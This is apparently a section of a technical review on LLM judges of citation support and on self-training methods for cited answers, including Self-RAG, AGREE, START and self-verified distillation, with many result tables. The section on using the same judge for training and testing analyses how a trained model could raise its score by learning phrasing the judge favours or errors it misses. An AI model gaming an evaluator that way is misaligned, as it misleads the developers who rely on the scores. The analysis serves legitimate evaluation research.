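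| Test set | TRUE: supported | TRUE: unsupported | GPT-4: supported | GPT-4: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short answers) | 86 | 16 | 84 | 20 |
| LFQA (paragraph-length answers) | 64 | 2 | 90 | 30 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 69 | 32 | 83 | 39 |
| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 45 | 36 | 72 | 53 |

TRUE accepts supported claims at more than 5 times the rate of unsupported ones on short answers, but at only about 1.3 times the rate on specialists' questions, where filtering would hardly change the data. Its ratio on LFQA is excellent but is based on only two false acceptances.

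Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two thirds, the model had missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or failed to draw a conclusion that the evidence required. Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page while the model had only an extract, so some of these are not really the model's mistakes. Human labels can also be wrong. Honovich and colleagues checked 80 examples that all three of their best methods had got wrong and found faulty labels in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

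Newer judges are better, but the choice of judge still matters. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on the same four sets. A standard entailment model was the best on short answers, with an AUC of 90%, but close to guessing on LFQA, at 53%. MiniCheck, a specialised entailment model, reached 85% on LFQA, so the weakness is not common to all entailment models. Choosing the scorer with the best average on three of the sets worked badly on the fourth, so developers need some human labels from their own material before they can trust a judge.

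A prompted language model is more consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 had AUCs of 73% to 92% across the four sets, but cost about a hundred times as much to run. Ding and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models agreed closely with each other (0.83) but only moderately with people (0.47). Faulty human labels may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Requiring both models to approve a claim would therefore catch far fewer errors than requiring approval from two independent judges.

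Language models can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the task. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from long cited reports and agreed with a language model 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%, which illustrates why AIS tests for clarity first.

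Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *CiteGuard*. They tested GPT-4o on sentences from computer science papers and the papers these sentences cite. It accepted no wrong citations, but with only the abstract as evidence it also rejected more than 80% of the correct ones. With the full text it still rejected over 60%, sometimes because it lacked the knowledge of the field to handle small differences in terminology.

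Agreement can be much higher on other material. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three recent models matched human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. GPT-5.2 still rejected 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging citations from New Bing, but New Bing ran on GPT-4, and Yue and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the result. The overlap is often greater in self-training, where the judge may be the same model that wrote the answers.

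### How often real citations hold up

In 2023, a human audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that AI search engines often cited sources that did not support their fluent answers. In ALCE's tests that year, the cited passages fully supported 51% of ChatGPT's statements on ELI5 and 44% to 49% of GPT-4's.

Recent figures for unsupported citations are often lower, but they depend heavily on the judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran four open models with and without the prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that review scientific literature. Five judges checked the same outputs. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient judge to between 14% and 18% with the strictest. Three of the judges, compared on 300 cited sentences, mostly agreed on which citations were supported.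 But when one of them flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports, can make mistakes at more points because they pass information between several models. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the three top-ranked open-source systems on a standard benchmark. For each model in a system, they checked whether its sentences followed from the material it had received and carried the right citations. The models that assembled the final reports made mistakes in 17%, 31% and 93% of the sampled sentences. The 93% came from the system that used a small model throughout. Models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. These rates don't measure how many claims in the finished reports were unsupported, because each sentence was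 compared with what the model had received rather than with the original web pages. The judge's labels matched human ones in 76% of 50 test cases.

In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, only about 31% of the errors the final model made in the report were statements that its material did not support. The rest were faulty citations, such as missing or incomplete ones. Discarding those sentences would waste good material that a corrected citation could save. Goo and colleagues tried to correct citations by searching the other retrieved passages for a better match. When the right passage existed, a simple word-matching program ranked it first 69% of the time. But in the systems' real outputs, most of the claims that truly lacked support had no better passage to cite.

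### What judge errors do to the training data

Goo and colleagues also tested their five judges on 208 human-labeled scientific claims, and the results let us estimate how each judge would perform as a filter. The last two columns are calculated from the two acceptance rates, assuming that 60 of every 100 sampled claims have support, as in the earlier example.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Claims kept per 100 | Kept claims that are supported |
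|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% | 72 | 75% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% | 33 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% | 31 | 90% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% | 20 | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 3% | 16 | 93% |

Switching from the most lenient judge to GPT-4o raises the share of supported claims from 75% to 90%, but leaves less than half as much data. The strictest judge raises the share by only about three more points and halves the remaining data. The figures for the strict judges are based on only a few false acceptances, so the differences between them are unreliable.

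These rates do not carry over to other material either. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims in this test, but in the audit, where it was the strictest judge, it flagged at most about 18% of all citations. It must have rejected a much smaller share of the supported claims there, perhaps because the systems' sentences stayed closer to the wording of their sources.

Much of the difference between the judges is a matter of where they draw the line. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of them to catch the same share of unsupported claims, they performed about equally well. A developer can therefore choose how strict to be. Goo and colleagues give a rule for this. Take n citations that people have marked unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and reject any new citation that scores no higher than number k on the list, where

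k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. This catches a new unsupported citation with probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score.

The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues set theirs to catch 90% of errors in a test where the errors were mismatched passages from the same paper, which are easy to spot. When the passage was on topic but did not support the claim, the same threshold caught only 37% of errors. Since self-training tends to leave a model with the errors that its filter misses, a threshold set before the first round would probably become too lenient.

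Errors also add up over long answers. If every sentence has to pass and the errors are independent, a judge that accepts 46% of supported sentences will pass only 2% of fully supported five-sentence answers. Even a judge that accepts 90% will pass only 59% of them. Real errors are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but a strict filter still favours short answers. Scoring each sentence and keeping answers above a certain average would reduce this bias but let some unsupported sentences through.

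When a judge accepts a false answer, the error is likely to be in a small detail. For example, a passage might state that workers began digging the Suez Canal in 1859 and that it opened ten years later. A judge that matches the year and the topic may accept the claim that the canal opened in 1859.

False rejections add no errors to the accepted answers, but they change the mix of answer types. Suppose half of a model's good answers paraphrase a single passage and half combine several, and the filter accepts 90% of the first kind and 45% of the second. Paraphrases then outnumber combined answers two to one among the good answers accepted. If the model learns to reproduce that mix, the same filter will raise the ratio to four to one after a second round and eight to one after a third.

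The 45% is an assumption, but ALCE's closed-book results give good reason to expect a gap, because they show that more complete answers can have less support. On ELI5, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the reference claims when it answered without documents, compared with 12.0% when it had five passages. But when a program attached the closest matching passage to each closed-book statement, citation recall was only 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for answers written from the passages. Gao and colleagues found that the closed-book answers were often correct but unlike anything the search had returned. A support filter would discard most of them and keep the less complete answers written from the passages. Choi and colleagues warn that filtering with an overly strict judge could limit what a model learns, though they did not train a model to measure the effect.

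## Self-RAG: labelling training text with support judgements instead of discarding it

An overly strict judge does less damage if developers write its verdicts into the training data instead of using them to decide what to discard. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model this way in *SELF-RAG*, which is short for "self-reflective retrieval-augmented generation". In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a program retrieves passages and gives them to the model along with the question. As it writes, Self-RAG marks whether it needs a passage and whether the sentence it has just written follows from that passage.

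The four types of mark, which Asai and colleagues call reflection tokens, are extra entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces them the same way it produces words.

| Type | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether a passage would help with what comes next | yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| Relevance | Whether the passage has useful information for the request | relevant, irrelevant |
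| Support | Whether the passage establishes the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | How helpful the whole answer is | 1 to 5 |

None of them records whether a statement is true, and the usefulness grade explicitly leaves accuracy aside.

### Two models and a set of old answers

Asai and colleagues first used GPT-4 to label 12,594 examples for retrieval, 19,317 for relevance, 11,181 for support and 3,831 for usefulness. They checked 20 labels of each type by hand and agreed with 95% of those for retrieval and relevance, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness.

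Labelling everything with GPT-4 would have been expensive and hard for others to reproduce, so the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, to predict GPT-4's labels. They call this model the critic. On examples it had not seen, its labels matched GPT-4's about 94% of the time for retrieval and support, 80% for relevance and 74% for usefulness.

The critic then annotated 145,619 requests that already had answers. About 92,000 came from general collections of instructions, and the rest from datasets that test knowledge, such as Natural Questions and FEVER. People wrote some of the answers, and other language models wrote many of the rest. Asai and colleagues then trained a second model, the generator, to predict both the answers and the labels. Users interact only with the generator, which produces the labels itself.

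One request was to identify the two types of computer memory. The first sentence of the existing answer describes primary memory as memory the computer can access directly. The critic judged that a passage would help, so the program inserted an encyclopedia passage on computer memory before that sentence. The critic labelled the passage relevant and the sentence fully supported.

The next sentence in the answer explains that primary memory is fast but volatile, so it loses its data when the power goes off. For this sentence, the program inserted a passage on semiconductor memory, which lists primary storage as an example of volatile memory but doesn't explain what volatile means. The critic labelled the sentence partially supported, and gave the whole answer a 5 for usefulness. The generator learned to produce all of this text except the passages, which it only read.

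The program found these passages by searching with both the request and the answer. When the search returned several, it chose one that the critic judged relevant and at least partly supportive. If there was none, it inserted one of the others at random and kept the unfavourable label. For example, the training text for an answer about delegating tasks included a passage about software design workshops, labelled irrelevant.

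Preparing the data this way is a form of post-rationalization, which means writing the answer first and then citing a passage that was not used to write it. The finished training text puts the passage before the sentence, so the generator learns to write from a passage. But the passages in training are probably more supportive than those the generator will get in use, when there is no finished answer to search with.

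### How labelling differs from filtering

Self-RAG's training data keep the sentence about volatile memory, which a strict filter would have removed. For a given request and passage, the generator learns two things about each sentence:

P(sentence, support label) = P(sentence) × P(support label | sentence)

The first factor is the model's tendency to write the sentence, which training raises for unsupported sentences as well as supported ones. The second is the judgement of support. Because the support label comes after the sentence, it cannot affect how that sentence is written. It is useful only when the system can choose between several candidates.

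Self-RAG is closer to distillation than to strict self-training. The generator never trains on its own answers, and it learns GPT-4's judgements through the critic.

One advantage of keeping all the text is that supported claims a strict judge rejects by mistake stay in the data, though with the wrong label. Another is that the generator trains on unsupported sentences labelled as such, unlike a model trained only on accepted text. Developers can also wait until after training to decide how strict to be.

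The disadvantage is that the generator learns to repeat the critic's mistakes. If the critic's disagreements with GPT-4 were independent of GPT-4's disagreements with people, the critic's support labels would match a person's about 84% of the time (0.90 × 0.935). This figure is rough because the 90% comes from only 20 examples. Even with more accurate labels, the generator would still learn from the critic's judgements of answers by people and other models, but it has to judge its own sentences, which may be wrong in different ways.

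### Choosing sentences at run time

Self-RAG does its selecting while it writes. Before each sentence, it estimates the probability that a passage would help, and searches if this is above a threshold. It then writes one candidate sentence from each retrieved passage and scores the candidates:

score = P(sentence) + w_rel × s_rel + w_sup × s_sup + w_use × s_use

Each s is a single number calculated from the probabilities of one type of label. For relevance, it is the probability of "relevant". For support, it is the probability of "fully" plus half the probability of "partially". For usefulness, it is an average of the five grades, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The developer sets the weights w, which default to 1 for relevance and support and 0.5 for usefulness. The system keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence and returns the best complete one at the end.

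Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model writes two candidate answers from different passages. The first is "It opened in November 1869, after ten years of digging", from a passage that gives only the opening date. The second is "It opened in 1869", from a passage that gives that year. The numbers below are made up.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| P(sentence) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
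| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of fully / partially / not supported | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Support | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Score with a support weight of 1 | **2.30** | 2.15 |
| Score with a support weight of 2 | 2.90 | **3.00** |

The second candidate ranks first once the support weight passes 1.6. Both sentences are true, so the heavier weight makes the answer less informative but no more accurate.

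Developers can also set a hard rule that drops any sentence the model labels as unsupported. That rule would most likely keep both candidates here, because the label "not at all" has a low probability for each.

### Better citations, similar answers

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same requests and answers, but without labels or passages. This comparison model received passages only during testing. The first four rows of the table are for ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions in the ALCE benchmark. The other rows give accuracy on questions about obscure subjects (PopQA), trivia questions (TriviaQA), health claims to mark true or false (PubHealth) and school science exams (ARC-Challenge).

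| | Self-RAG, 7B | Same answers, no labels or passages | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 66.9 | 5.0 | 65.1 |
| Citation recall | 67.8 | 7.5 | 76.6 |
| Reference answers included | 30.0 | 31.0 | 40.7 |
| Fluency (MAUVE) | 74.3 | 51.2 | 79.7 |
| PopQA | 54.9 | 48.7 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA | 66.4 | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth | 72.4 | 64.3 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.3 | 65.8 | 75.3 |

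The improvement in citations is large, but it doesn't show how much the support labels contributed. The comparison model was instructed to cite passages but had not been trained to do so. Self-RAG writes each sentence from a particular passage, so it always has something to cite. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained to cite passages without support labels.

Self-RAG's answers were no more correct than the comparison model's on ASQA, but they scored between 1.5 and 9 points higher on the other four datasets. Gao and colleagues had also found no gain in correctness on ASQA when they picked the best-supported of four ChatGPT answers.

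To find out which parts mattered, Asai and colleagues trained smaller versions on 50,000 examples and removed one part at a time. All the figures measure correctness, and those for ASQA come from only 150 questions.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Trained without labels, always with the top passage | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
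| Uses only the top passage at run time | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Ignores the support score at run time | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Searches only when it produces the label "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | not tested |
| Never searches | 24.7 | 73.0 | not tested |

Ignoring the support score lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, which could easily be chance on 150 questions. Its effect on citations was clearer. When the researchers gave it more weight on ASQA, citation precision rose but fluency fell. They explain that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. A heavy support weight therefore favours shorter answers, as a strict filter does. The 7B model also scored slightly higher than the 13B one for factual precision in biographies, which the researchers attribute to its shorter answers.

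The result for the retrieval label is more worrying. When the model searched only if it produced "yes", its accuracy was barely higher than with no search at all on PopQA questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, where a model most needs to look things up. Asai and colleagues got round the problem by searching whenever the probability of "yes" was above 0.2. One likely reason is that the critic learned which requests call for facts in general, but had no information about which facts the generator already knew.

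Self-RAG learned to rely on its passages. When it answered a question correctly, the answer was missing from the retrieved passages only 2% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for three ordinary instruction-trained models.

### When the model approves its own mistake

The researchers also had people check 50 outputs, taken from PopQA and a set of biographies. The checkers agreed with the model's support labels 90% of the time on PopQA and 85% on the biographies, close to the rough estimate for the critic. They judged 92.5% of the PopQA answers and 70% of the biographies to be both plausible and supported, the test DeepMind used for GopherCite. Those two figures exclude answers that the model had marked as unsupported or based on an irrelevant passage.

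Asked in a PopQA question who wrote *The Lie*, the model answered Sam Harris and cited a passage about his book *Lying*. It labelled the passage relevant and the sentence fully supported, and rated its answer 5 for usefulness. A hard rule against unsupported sentences would not have caught this mistake, and giving support more weight in the scoring would have favoured it.

The model made a different error in a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov. It correctly labelled the first sentence fully supported. Continuing with the same passage, it then added that Bodrov was born in Moscow and headed a producers' guild, neither of which the passage mentions, and gave those sentences no support label. The checkers therefore counted the labels as correct but the biography as only partly supported, which helps explain how 85% of the labels could be right when only 70% of the biographies passed.

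### Later comparisons

Several later papers have tested the accuracy of Self-RAG's answers but not its citations, where it had improved most. In *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Chen (2025) reran the method on Llama 3, a newer model, and compared it with ordinary retrieval, giving each system the same search program and ten passages per question.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
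|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary retrieval | 42.1 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Self-RAG | 38.0 | 57.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary retrieval | 54.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 75.4 |

Self-RAG did worse than the untrained model on three of the four sets. Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3, which had no special training for retrieval, beat both by a wide margin. Zhou and Chen also list reproductions by two other groups. The one based on Mistral 7B did much better than the original on science exams (74.9) and about as well on the other two sets tested. The one based on Llama 3 did worse than the original on all three. Zhou and Chen conclude that training a language model this way takes heavy customisation. They were promoting a rival approach that trains the search program instead, but their rerun suggests that Self-RAG's accuracy gains depended on the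 model it started from.

Checking the retrieved passages before the model writes may help more on obscure questions than on science exams. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey, lists PopQA scores of 54.9 for the original Self-RAG and 61.8 for Self-CRAG, a variant that adds this check and can search the web if the passages look poor. On science exams the two were level. The survey copied these scores from the original papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

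*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) tested systems on completing rare facts, such as where a little-known person studied. Self-RAG got 54.2% exactly right, compared with 37.1% for RECOMP, which condenses the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Alam and colleagues' own system reached 58.6% using a Llama 2 chat model of the same size with no fine-tuning. It searched for several phrasings of each relation, such as "alma mater" for "educated at", and had GPT-4o mini summarise the results first, so some of its lead may come from having a stronger model read the passages.

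## Models retrained on their own cited answers

Self-RAG's generator learned from answers written by people and other models. Other researchers have had a model write its own cited answers, then trained it on the ones that passed an automatic check.

### Early versions

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, ran one round of this with a method they call AGREE. They took 2,500 questions from Natural Questions, 1,000 claims from FEVER and 1,000 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which need several steps of reasoning. They ignored the reference answers. For each question or claim, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages and sampled four answers.

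The entailment model TRUE then compared every sentence with every passage. If the best passage scored above 0.7, a program cited it after the sentence. If no passage scored above 0.5, the program added the sentence to a list of unsupported statements at the end of the answer. The best-supported of the four answers went into the training data, along with its citations and its list.

AGREE therefore ranks answers without requiring a minimum score. One training example asks whether Robert Wadlow could have looked down on the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster. The answer correctly gives Wadlow's height as 8 feet 11 inches, but none of the five passages mentions it. A strict filter would have discarded the answer. AGREE kept it and listed that sentence as unsupported.

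The table shows results for text-bison, a Google model. QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Neither QAMPARI nor ASQA was in the training data. Correctness measures how many of the reference answers appear in the response.

| | Natural Questions | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, prompted with examples | 52.1 | 47.3 | 22.7 |
| Citation recall, after training | 67.9 | 65.9 | 60.1 |
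| Citation recall, with extra searches | 70.1 | 73.2 | 62.9 |
| Correctness, prompted with examples | 47.6 | 39.5 | 20.3 |
| Correctness, after training | 50.0 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| Correctness, with extra searches | 53.1 | 40.9 | 20.9 |

Training greatly improved the citations but barely changed correctness. Ye and colleagues attribute the small change in correctness to the passages, which were the same before and after training. Correctness improved a little more when the system used the list of unsupported statements to search again. For example, when asked where the largest recorded wave occurred, the trained model first named Lituya Bay in Alaska without a citation. A search for that sentence found a passage about a wave 524 metres high, and the model rewrote its answer based on that passage.

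The quality of the samples also limits what the filter can do. Ye and colleagues raised Llama 2 13B's citation recall on ASQA from 38.2 to 50.2 by training it on its own best answers. Recall reached 58.5 when they trained it on text-bison's best answers instead.

In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) trained a system that searches, reads the results, decides whether to search again and then writes an answer. They started with 2,000 questions and ran two rounds of training. To filter the training data, a language model ranked several continuations that the system sampled at each step, without an answer key or an entailment test. Accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of questions that need more than one fact, rose from 70.3% to 76.1%. The training covered searching as well as writing, which may be why correctness improved more than it did with AGREE.

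The system also checked whether its draft answers were relevant and supported by what it had found, but these checks added only about 0.5 to 1 point. In a pilot, having people filter the data slightly hurt performance, perhaps because it left fewer training examples.

### START begins with invented documents

Huang and colleagues' START is a fuller test of the idea because it runs for three rounds and requires every statement to pass. It uses the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had no training in following instructions. Only 3.24% of that model's samples passed the filter, so training that started from it would have had few examples to use.

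Huang and colleagues therefore warmed the model up on artificial examples, which it produced itself in five steps:

1. The model answers a question closed-book, in at most five statements.
2. It splits the answer into single claims.
3. A program sorts the claims into random groups.
4. The model writes a document of about 100 words for each group, and the program adds irrelevant documents written for other questions.
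5. The program goes back to the original answer and cites, for each claim, the document written from it.

The researchers did this for 5,000 ELI5-style questions. The cited documents fully supported 92.3% of the statements, as measured with TRUE. The researchers used only a fifth of the examples for the warm-up, to keep the model's later samples varied.

The high support rate is not evidence that the statements are true, because the model wrote the documents from its own answers. Suppose its closed-book answer wrongly gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened. The model then writes a document with the same date, which fully supports the wrong answer.

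The problem continues after the warm-up, because START samples its later answers using the same questions and documents. If those documents give 1859, an answer of 1869 will fail. START's training data contain no retrieved documents, so real ones first appear in the tests.

This may do less harm than it seems to. The model reads the documents before it answers, so it may mostly learn to report what they contain, which is useful when the documents are real. But the training cannot correct a date that the model has wrong.

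### Picking a winner and using the losers

In each round, the warmed-up model writes several answers to every question. An answer gets a reward of zero unless TRUE finds that the cited documents support every one of its statements. Otherwise

reward = comprehensiveness / robustness

Comprehensiveness is the share of claims in the original closed-book answer that the new answer also makes. Huang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.8 for it. Robustness compares how likely the model is to write the answer with and without the irrelevant documents:

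robustness = P(answer | question, relevant documents) / P(answer | question, all documents)

A robustness value near 1 means that the irrelevant documents made little difference. But robustness is in the denominator, so the reward keeps rising as robustness falls below 1, where the irrelevant documents made the answer more likely. For example, an answer with 80% of the claims and a robustness of 0.8 scores the same as one with all of them and a robustness of 1.

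The model is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each question. Ordinary rejection sampling would stop there and throw the other answers away. START pairs the winner with two kinds of loser: answers that had good support but left claims out, and answers that covered the claims but lacked support. It then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winner more likely relative to the loser without needing a reward model. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

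−log σ(β log[P(w)/P₀(w)] − β log[P(l)/P₀(l)])

P₀ is the probability under the model before this step, β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that model, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns score differences into probabilities in WebGPT's reward model.

### Three rounds

Huang and colleagues report citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall into one number:

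F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For ELI5, correctness is the share of reference claims that the answer contains. The last column gives the share of each model's samples that passed the filter at the start of the next round.

| | ASQA correctness | ASQA F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 F1 | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA F1 | Samples passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 39.2 | 23.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 61.2 | 9.5 | 42.5% |
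| After round 1 | 42.2 | 72.0 | 11.3 | 48.9 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 90.2% |
| After round 2 | 42.9 | 78.5 | 10.0 | 65.3 | 72.7 | 53.0 | 95.9% |
| After round 3 | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 58.2 | not reported |

The rise from 23.5 to 80.0 on ASQA somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Llama 2 13B scored 38.9 without training when its prompt included two worked examples, so the warm-up left the model worse at citing real documents than a good prompt did. The gain over that prompt is still large, at 41 points, and it came mainly from the model's own samples. Training on the artificial examples for up to ten passes never matched a single round of sampling and selection.

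In the strongest comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model on answers from two larger models, and START scored higher than both versions after one round. The version trained on answers that Llama 3 70B wrote to START's questions, using START's documents, reached an F1 of 56.9 on ASQA. The version trained on answers from Mixtral 8x7B reached 64.2.

Correctness rose by five points on ASQA. On StrategyQA it jumped in the first round, then fell by almost four points over the next two. On ELI5 it fell in every round, from 11.9 to 9.6, while citation F1 rose from 10.0 to 65.6. Each ELI5 question has three reference claims, so over 1,000 questions the final model's answers included about 290 of the 3,000 claims, compared with about 360 after the warm-up.

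The ablations help to explain the fall. These are the scores after three rounds:

| | ASQA correctness | ASQA F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 |
| Without warm-up | 28.6 | 62.4 | 6.4 | 42.2 |
| Without preference pairs | 40.7 | 57.0 | 11.9 | 25.7 |

Without preference pairs, START is just rejection sampling fine-tuning. Trained this way, the model ended with exactly the same ELI5 correctness as after the warm-up, but its citations improved far less than with the pairs. So the pairs seem to be responsible for most of the citation improvement on ELI5 and also for the lost content. This is a little surprising, because the pairs were partly meant to discourage answers that leave things out.

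I suspect the invented documents are the reason. In training, they contain nearly every claim in the reference answer, so a model can write a complete answer using only what they support. The web pages retrieved for ELI5 often lack the reference claims, so a model that still uses only what its documents support leaves those claims out.

The trade-off is clearer in the version without a warm-up. Over three rounds, its citation F1 on ASQA rose from 34.4 to 62.4, while its correctness fell from 35.7 to 28.6. The training would have seemed to be going well if judged by citation F1 alone.

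### What is left to learn at 96%

By the third round, 95.9% of the samples passed, so the filter was removing about one answer in 25. A simple formula shows how little that can teach. If a share a of the samples passes, then keeping only those moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of

−ln a

This calculation assumes the same pass rate for every question and gives 0.86 nats in the first round, 0.10 in the second and 0.04 in the third. For comparison, WebGPT's best-of-64 sampling moved the answers by 3.2 nats. In START's last round, nearly all the remaining pressure came from the ranking and the preference pairs.

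The model had mastered citing documents that it had written itself, but it could still improve at citing real ones. On real documents, TRUE found support for 76% of its statements on ASQA and for 60% to 62% on the other two sets. Even at 76%, an answer with four statements would pass in full only about a third of the time if the errors were independent. Sampling answers to questions paired with retrieved documents would have given the filter plenty of failures to reject, and it seems the obvious thing to try next.

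### The same judge in training and testing

START used the entailment model TRUE both to filter its training data and to grade citations in its tests. On ELI5, TRUE also graded correctness, by checking whether each answer entailed the reference claims. AGREE has the same weakness of using TRUE for both training data and evaluation, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that TRUE's abilities limit both.

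To see why this matters, let q be the share of statements that really have support, and t and f the judge's acceptance rates for supported and unsupported statements. The measured score is then

qt + (1 − q)f

Training can raise this score by raising q, which is the aim. It can also raise the score by raising t, if the model learns phrasing that the judge recognises, or f, if the model learns to make the kinds of mistake that the judge misses.

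START's citation recall on ASQA was 76.2%. If TRUE accepted 86% of supported statements and 16% of unsupported ones, as Li and colleagues found on short answers, then 86% of START's statements would really have had support. If training had raised those acceptance rates to a hypothetical 95% and 50%, the same recall would mean that only 58% had support, and the two cases can't be told apart from the automatic score alone.

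Huang and colleagues had two annotators check answers from five systems. The annotators found full support for 76.2% of START's statements (the match with the ASQA figure is a coincidence), partial support for 18.3% and none for 5.5%. The next table compares their verdicts with TRUE's citation recall, averaged over the three test sets. FGR was trained on ChatGPT's answers and then improved with reinforcement learning.

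| | TRUE's average | Fully supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| START | 66.2 | 76.2 |
| FGR | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Self-RAG | 40.8 | 45.7 |
| Trained on Llama 3 70B's answers | 39.2 | 54.6 |

The annotators scored all four systems higher than TRUE did, and START's lead over FGR and Self-RAG was slightly larger in their scores. If START had learned to exploit TRUE's mistakes, we would expect TRUE to overrate it, at least compared with the other systems. The annotators' scores are therefore reasonably good evidence that most of the improvement in citations is real.

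The study was small, however, with ten questions from each test set per system. It covered only the final model, so we can't tell from it whether TRUE became less reliable from one round to the next. It also leaves unclear what happened to the content of the answers. The annotators gave START 4.6 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, ahead of ChatGPT's 4.4, which is hard to reconcile with the falling score on ELI5. Without ratings for the warmed-up model, we can't say whether people would have noticed the fall.

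### Filtering with no documents

START's documents add no facts that the model didn't already have, so they may not be needed. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) used no documents. They discarded the reference solutions to maths, science and programming problems and had the model judge its own answers.

The model writes eight solutions to each problem and puts each one through three checks. In the first, it guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the solution is complete and correct. Each check runs five times, and a solution has to pass every time. For each problem, the model trains on the first solution that passes.

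This table gives the average gain for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two tests in each subject. (The abstract's larger figures of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points are the two gains added together.)

| | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unfiltered solutions | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| Training on solutions that passed | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

A model can therefore improve by using its own judgement, and in programming it got better with the filter and worse without it. I would be cautious about the 8.4 points in maths, because that was the best result from the nine combinations of sample size and strictness that Lee and Liang tried. The other eight averaged 3.4 points, only one point more than training with no filter.

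The same checks also work at run time, but then need up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model needs one call and did better in five of the six maths comparisons across three model sizes.

Self-judgement suits problems where a model can find its mistakes by rechecking its work. A model may well notice a dropped minus sign, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong date that it has learned. The prompt for the factual check also includes an instruction to "lean toward accepting statements unless they contain clear errors" when unsure. Anyone using this method on questions of fact would probably have to reverse that instruction, and would then discard many true answers about obscure subjects.

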